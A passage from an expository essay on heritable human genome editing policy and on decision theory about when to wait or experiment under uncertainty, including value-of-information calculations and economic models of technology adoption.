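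A law could make the check-ups compulsory, but research participants can normally withdraw whenever they like, and the granddaughter of an edited person never joined a study. The state would have to examine a healthy woman for life because of a choice her family made before she was born, and somebody might have to tell her about that choice first. *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada* notes that research ethics has little precedent for monitoring across generations, and reports a warning that such monitoring could expose families to abuse and psychological harm. It is also unclear what the monitoring would involve, or whether the state, a private institution or the parents would do it.

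*Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* describes how South Africa's 2024 guidelines put the duty on researchers instead, and required them to commit to long-term monitoring of anyone born after editing. A researcher can promise to offer check-ups for decades, but she can't promise that anyone will attend, and she will probably die before the cousins in the example have their child.

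Follow-up therefore can't justify the first use the way it helps to justify the blood-pressure trial, where volunteers agree to the tests and most harms would appear while researchers are still monitoring them. Researchers have to gather most of the evidence about safety for later generations before the pregnancy.

### What the 2020 commission required

In the National Academies and the Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), an international commission concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without undesired ones. It found that they could not yet do so. It also said that countries should hold a broad public debate before deciding whether to allow heritable editing.

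For any first use, the commission recommended four limits:

- The disease must be serious and caused by a single gene.
- The edit must turn the harmful version of the gene into one that is common in the population and known not to cause the disease.
- No embryo without the disease-causing genes should go through editing and transfer.
- The couple must have no other way, or only a very poor chance, of having a genetically related child without the disease.

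The commission also wanted evidence from "a significant cohort of edited human embryos", as quoted by the International Science Council. Researchers would have to show that they could select embryos with the intended edit, no mosaicism from the editing, and no more new mutations than comparable unedited embryos. They would then check each embryo before transfer, monitor the pregnancy and plan for long-term follow-up.

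Requiring a common version of the gene greatly reduces ignorance about its effects. Millions of people have lived with that version for many generations, so there is already a natural record of its long-term effects, much as cosmic rays provide one for particle colliders. He Jiankui's edits produced new versions of a gene, which had no such record. The natural record doesn't cover mistakes elsewhere in the DNA, so the commission also compared edited embryos with unedited ones. That comparison is only as good as the sample of cells from each embryo, and in November 2026 Wits University described sampling as still a major obstacle.

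These limits would keep the number of people at risk very small. Michèle Ramsay, a South African geneticist on the commission, thought fewer than 20 families in the world would qualify, according to BioWorld. But 20 healthy children would be weak evidence of safety. Even if every family stayed in touch, that result would be consistent with a chance of serious harm to the next child as high as 14%, by the formula behind the rule of three.

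### The moratorium and the companies

In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the cancer researcher Bruce Levine says that scientists "simply lack the tools to make it safe" now or for at least ten years. The organisations also see no compelling medical need, since gene therapy can treat serious diseases without affecting later generations. They want stronger legal bans, and want researchers who break them to lose funding, academic credit and access to equipment. They also say they fear for their field's reputation, which is a reasonable worry but not evidence about the danger to children.

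In November 2025 the same organisations added, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), that it would be irresponsible to proceed before researchers have safety data from several generations of non-human primates. Researchers can meet this condition without any human pregnancy, but it fits poorly with a ten-year moratorium. Rhesus monkeys take about four or five years to start breeding, so ten years would cover roughly two generations and hardly any old age. The organisations also say that applying the results to humans would still be technically uncertain. If that uncertainty were enough to rule out human use, as it was on Kass's strict view of IVF, the moratorium would never end.

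Companies had started to pursue the technique by then. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that she wanted her new company to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Undark (2026) reported that the company, later called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after what Tie described as a conflict between its founders. She then launched Origin Genomics in New York to correct the genes behind severe inherited diseases, and promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, that the company aims to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

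Another company, Preventive, belongs to Lucas Harrington, who trained with the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna. He says its work is still preclinical, meaning it involves no pregnancies. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that the company is looking at places with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so no company can lawfully begin such a trial there.

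Harrington argues in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that it is far easier to correct a few cells in an embryo than billions in an adult already damaged by the disease. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* (2026) adds that patients saved by gene therapy can still pass their mutations to their children, and there are more such patients every year.

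Both arguments are good reasons for preventing the disease before birth, but doctors can usually do that by choosing an embryo without it. If both parents carry one copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a 75% chance of escaping the disease. If one parent has sickle cell disease and the other carries a single copy of the gene, about half the embryos escape it. A couple's embryos will all have the disease only if both parents have it. There may be more couples like this as more patients survive to have children, so Ramsay's figure of 20 families could rise. For other couples, editing would expose the child to an unknown hazard to achieve what embryo selection already can.

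Research in 2026 has not removed the safety problem. In June, Chemical & Engineering News reported that base editing, a more precise method that changes single letters of DNA, "fixes some mutations and creates others" in human embryos, according to a news list kept by ISCT. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging ways of undoing edits challenge the long-standing ethical prohibition on germline editing.

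If an edit could be reversed, descendants could escape a harm that nobody foresaw, which would answer an important part of the objection from ignorance. But someone would first have to notice the harm and trace it to the edit, and nobody can compel the follow-up this requires. Undoing the intended edit might also bring back the disease, and it would leave any accidental changes elsewhere in the DNA in place.

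As of November 2026, no country's law explicitly permits heritable editing. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reported that the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and a co-author called in October for enforceable international standards. South Africa's ethics council withdrew the section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026 ended without a decision on whether to allow it. The lawyer Donrich Thaldar argued there that the constitutional right to make reproductive decisions should cover editing, so the state would have to justify restricting it. If South African courts agreed, anyone who objected because the effects are unknown would have to explain why unknown effects on a couple's descendants justify stopping the couple from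 using editing, when the state doesn't stop two carriers of a severe disease from conceiving without help.

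## When to wait and when to experiment: the value of information

People who say "not yet" to heritable editing expect to know more later. They may learn more by waiting, for instance as laboratory monkeys grow old, but some things can be learned only from the experiment itself. Economists and decision theorists have studied both cases, and one hypothetical example can illustrate most of what they found.

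Suppose a new technique is either safe or dangerous. Using it everywhere brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and does irreversible harm of 1,000 if it is dangerous. On the evidence, there is a 9 in 10 chance that it is safe. The expected value of full use now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and the value of abstaining is 0. If those are the only options, people should abstain.

Now suppose that running a trial would reduce the total value by 5 but reveal whether the technique is safe. People would then use the technique only if it was safe, so the trial's expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 85. A committee that compared only full use and abstention would reject a technique that is probably safe.

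The value of information is how much knowing something raises the expected value of the best choice. Here it is 90, so the trial would be worth running if it cost less than that.

### Why free evidence helps

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who maximises expected value. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner in 1931, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

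The proof is that someone who looks first can choose the best act for each case, instead of one act for every case, and can still do what she would have done without looking. Without the trial, people have to choose between an option that averages −10 and one that averages 0, so they get 0. With it, they get 100 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Evidence has no value only if no possible result would change the decision.

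The trial beats abstaining unless the chance of danger is above 95%, and it beats full use unless that chance is below 0.5%. So an optimist who thinks the chance is 2% and a pessimist who thinks it is 50% should both want the trial, even though they disagree about using the technique now.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out the conditions for Good's result. The evidence must be free, so gathering it must use up no money, time or opportunities. Gathering it must also not affect the events on which the decision depends. A trial that can injure people is not free in this sense, so Good's theorem alone cannot justify it.

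People must also draw the right conclusions from the evidence. Suppose the harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the trial wrongly passes a dangerous technique one time in ten. After a pass, the chance of danger is still about 1.1%, and full use has an expected value of about −11. A sensible committee would abstain whatever the result, so it should skip the trial and save the 5. A committee that treated a pass as proof of safety would do worse, with an expected value of 90 − 100 − 5 = −15. People who worry that small, harmless tests of stratospheric cooling will create momentum for the full project may have this mistake in mind.

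### When the trial itself can do harm

Suppose that if the technique is dangerous, the trial causes the full harm with probability q. The trial is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × q × 1,000 − 5 = 85 − 100q

so it is worth running only if q is below 0.85. The limit falls as the harm grows.

| Harm if the technique is dangerous | Value of full use now | Value of a trial that cannot do harm | The trial is worth running if q is below |
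|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | 85 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | −910 | 85 | 0.085 |
| 1,000,000 | −99,910 | 85 | 0.00085 |
| No upper limit | No finite value | 85 | No positive figure is low enough |

The third column stays at 85 however terrible full use might be, because people would drop a dangerous technique after a harmless trial. A committee therefore needs a bound on the harm the trial could do, but not on the harm full use could do. "Nobody knows how bad this could be if everyone used it" is a good objection to letting everyone use the technique now, but it is an objection to the trial only if the trial could cause the same harm.

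The bound on q must be tighter when the possible harm is larger. With a harm of 1,000, a committee needs only to be confident that q is below 0.85, which is a very loose requirement. With a harm of a million, it would need good evidence that q is below about 1 in 1,200.

A committee can also limit the size of the harm instead of its probability. The trial is worth running as long as q multiplied by the harm is below 850. If the harm cannot exceed 800, the trial is worth running even if a dangerous technique is certain to do that much harm during it. Limiting the harm helps with ignorance, because nobody has to estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has thought of. A sealed greenhouse limits the harm, and so does restricting a trial to forty volunteers, unless the drug could injure anybody else.

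The limit on q is much stricter for mirror bacteria, which could spread from a first experiment and promise only small benefits. If the gain were 10 instead of 100, a harmless trial would be worth only 4, and if the harm were also a million, q would have to be below 1 in 25,000. The water company's experiment would not be worth running even if it were harmless, because the trial would cost 5 and a city with clean water might gain no more than that from the new compound.

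Someone who objects to a trial because its possible harm has no upper limit has to give some reason to think that the trial makes such a harm more likely than refusing the trial does. On its own, the argument that no positive q is low enough to justify the trial would also rule out abstaining if abstaining had any chance of leading to unlimited harm. This is the paradox of precaution again. Biologists can give such a reason in the case of mirror bacteria, though nobody can for an act like dropping a pencil.

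In these sums, a gain to a later patient can offset a loss to a volunteer. Anyone who accepts a cap on the risk to participants will reject some trials that pass the test. The test is most useful where the people who might be harmed are also the people who might gain, as when a dying patient asks for an untested drug.

### Declining free evidence

Good's proof assumes that the person choosing gives each event a single probability. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example of what can happen without that assumption. Two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles in total, but nobody knows how many of each colour are in which urn. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A woman can bet that the marble is black, winning 3 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an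 expected value of 1.

Suppose that before she bets, someone offers to tell her for free which urn the coin picked. Say it picked the left one. That urn could contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the chance of black could now be anything from 0 to 1. If she judges a bet by the lowest expected value it could have, the value of this bet has fallen from 1 to −1, and she refuses it. She would also refuse it if the coin had picked the right urn. Because she can foresee this, she would pay almost 1 not to find out.

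A patient could be in a similar position. Suppose a drug works for exactly half of all patients. A genetic test divides patients into two equal groups, and nobody knows how well the drug works in either. Before the test, her chance of benefit is 50%. After it, her chance could be anything from 0 to 100%. If she dislikes unknown odds enough, she will take the drug without the test but refuse it after the test, whichever group she is in. She can reasonably decline the test, since she expects that the result would lead her to refuse a treatment she now thinks is worth having.

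Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, and they prefer a decision rule that never requires it. Their rule forbids choosing an option if another has a higher expected value on every probability the person takes seriously. It allows the woman to pay to remain ignorant but also allows her to listen. She could avoid the problem if she could decide beforehand to bet no matter what she heard, and then stick to that. A committee can do something similar by deciding in advance what it will do after each possible result of a trial.

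None of this counts against a trial that settles the question. Suppose the committee thinks the chance that the technique is dangerous is between 5% and 30%, and judges each option by its worst case in that range. Full use is then worth −230, abstaining 0, and the harmless trial 65. People who dislike unknown odds therefore have a strong reason to want a trial like this one, even though they have a reason to avoid evidence that would widen their range.

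### Choices that cannot be undone

Using a technique now can be better than never using it but worse than waiting. Suppose the chance of danger is 5%, so full use now has an expected value of 95 − 50 = 45. Suppose also that scientists will find out within a year whether the technique is dangerous, even if nobody uses it, and that a year's delay reduces the benefit from 100 to 90. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so it is much better than starting now.

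The case for waiting depends on the harm being irreversible. If people could undo all the harm as soon as they discovered it, they should start now, because they would get the full 100 if the technique was safe and lose almost nothing if it was dangerous.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, separately that year, argued that people who expect to learn more about what wild land is worth have a reason to delay developing it, even if they do not mind risk. If they leave a valley alone, they can still build a dam there next year, but once they have flooded it they cannot get the old valley back.

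The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, someone who waited a year and checked the new evidence before deciding whether to use the technique would expect 85.5, while someone who waited and used it without checking would expect 35.5, so the information is worth 50. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the option value that economists use to study investment, which is the net value of waiting. Here that is 85.5 − 45 = 40.5, which is lower because waiting also loses some of the benefit.

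Abstaining can be irreversible too. The woman with the untreatable blood infection will be dead within a week, so waiting a year for better evidence would take away her only option. The economist Charles Kolstad noticed a milder version of this problem in climate policy. If a government spends heavily on pollution control and then learns that the damage is small, it cannot get the money back right away. A reviewer who appeals to option value therefore has to compare the options that each choice would rule out.

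The argument is also weaker when harm builds up gradually. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) considers a substance, such as a greenhouse gas, whose harm depends on the total amount people have used. Scientists will know more about the danger later. This gives people a reason to use more now, since they can adjust their later use to what scientists find. It also gives them a reason to use less now, since they may learn that the substance is very toxic and regret having used so much.

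Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. In several versions of the model, the prospect of better science justifies cutting back now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. With the most common formula, the condition holds only for people who would accept an even chance of doubling or halving what they consume.

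Many people would refuse that gamble. For them, better information is a reason to use more of the substance now, because they expect to manage the danger well and so worry less about the future. If they cannot get rid of the substance faster than it decays naturally, the possibility of bad news is also a reason to use less now, though it does not always outweigh the first effect. In one of the paper's simulations, with people who would accept the gamble, better information cuts early use from 10 to 4 without this limit and to less than 2 with it.

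### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

So far, waiting has been worthwhile because scientists would discover the truth whether or not anybody used the technique. Two economic models of new technology differ on this assumption, and both use artificial intelligence as their example.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) models a new technology that raises growth in every sector but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors have adopted the technology. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

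In one illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors would be unable to stop using the technology. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology would do more damage and a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous later gains.

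Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, responds partly to calls for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He assumes that people discover a harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Under these assumptions, people would learn nothing about harms during a pause.

Suppose the technique can be used in two periods. In each period of full use it brings +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is again 10%. If waiting reveals whether it is dangerous, it does so by the end of the first period. If only use reveals this, the chance of discovering a danger equals the share of people who use the technique in the first period. The table gives the best plan and its expected value in each case.

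| | Waiting reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop using it | Wait, then use it if it is safe: 90 | Use it fully, then stop if it is dangerous: 80 |
| People cannot stop using it | Wait, then use it if it is safe: 90 | Start with 45% of people, then extend it to everyone if no danger appears: about 10 |

If only use reveals the truth, waiting is worth 0, because people know no more in the second period than in the first. Full use in the first period loses 10 on average, but the information gained is worth more than that. If people cannot stop, learning leads to much larger losses, because everybody who starts is stuck with any harm. Starting with some people is still slightly better than abstaining.

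Learning by doing makes pessimists bolder and optimists a little more careful when the choice is irreversible. If the chance of danger were 5%, for example, optimists would use the technique on everyone if they expected to learn nothing. The possibility of learning makes them start with 95% of people, so that fewer are stuck if the technique turns out to be dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without adopting it widely. They accept that people might learn from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans agrees that laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, where the test resembles real conditions, but expects them to miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but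 affect behaviour more broadly once everybody uses it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

His model often understates how useful small experiments are, because it assumes that a trial on 1% of people has only a 1% chance of revealing a danger. That estimate is too low for a common, fast-acting harm like TGN1412's, which showed up in a trial with six volunteers. It is more accurate for a rare harm, which a small trial will probably miss.

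Most disputes over experiments involve both kinds of learning. During the pandemic, doctors could learn quickly by waiting, because millions of people were catching the virus anyway and doctors could count how many of the young ones died. That was a good reason to delay a challenge trial by some weeks, although people were dying during the delay. Doctors could have learned something about IVF from monkeys, and climate scientists will learn something about sulphur from the next large volcanic eruption.

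The reviewer would learn something by waiting for longer animal studies, but nobody will learn what ten years of the new blood-pressure drug does to people unless some people take it for ten years.

She might prefer to wait until another country has tried the drug. Her committee would then learn something by waiting, but only because someone else had accepted the risk. Gans points out that when one country can learn from another's experience, countries tend to do too little of the learning themselves. If every committee waits for someone else's results, no results arrive.
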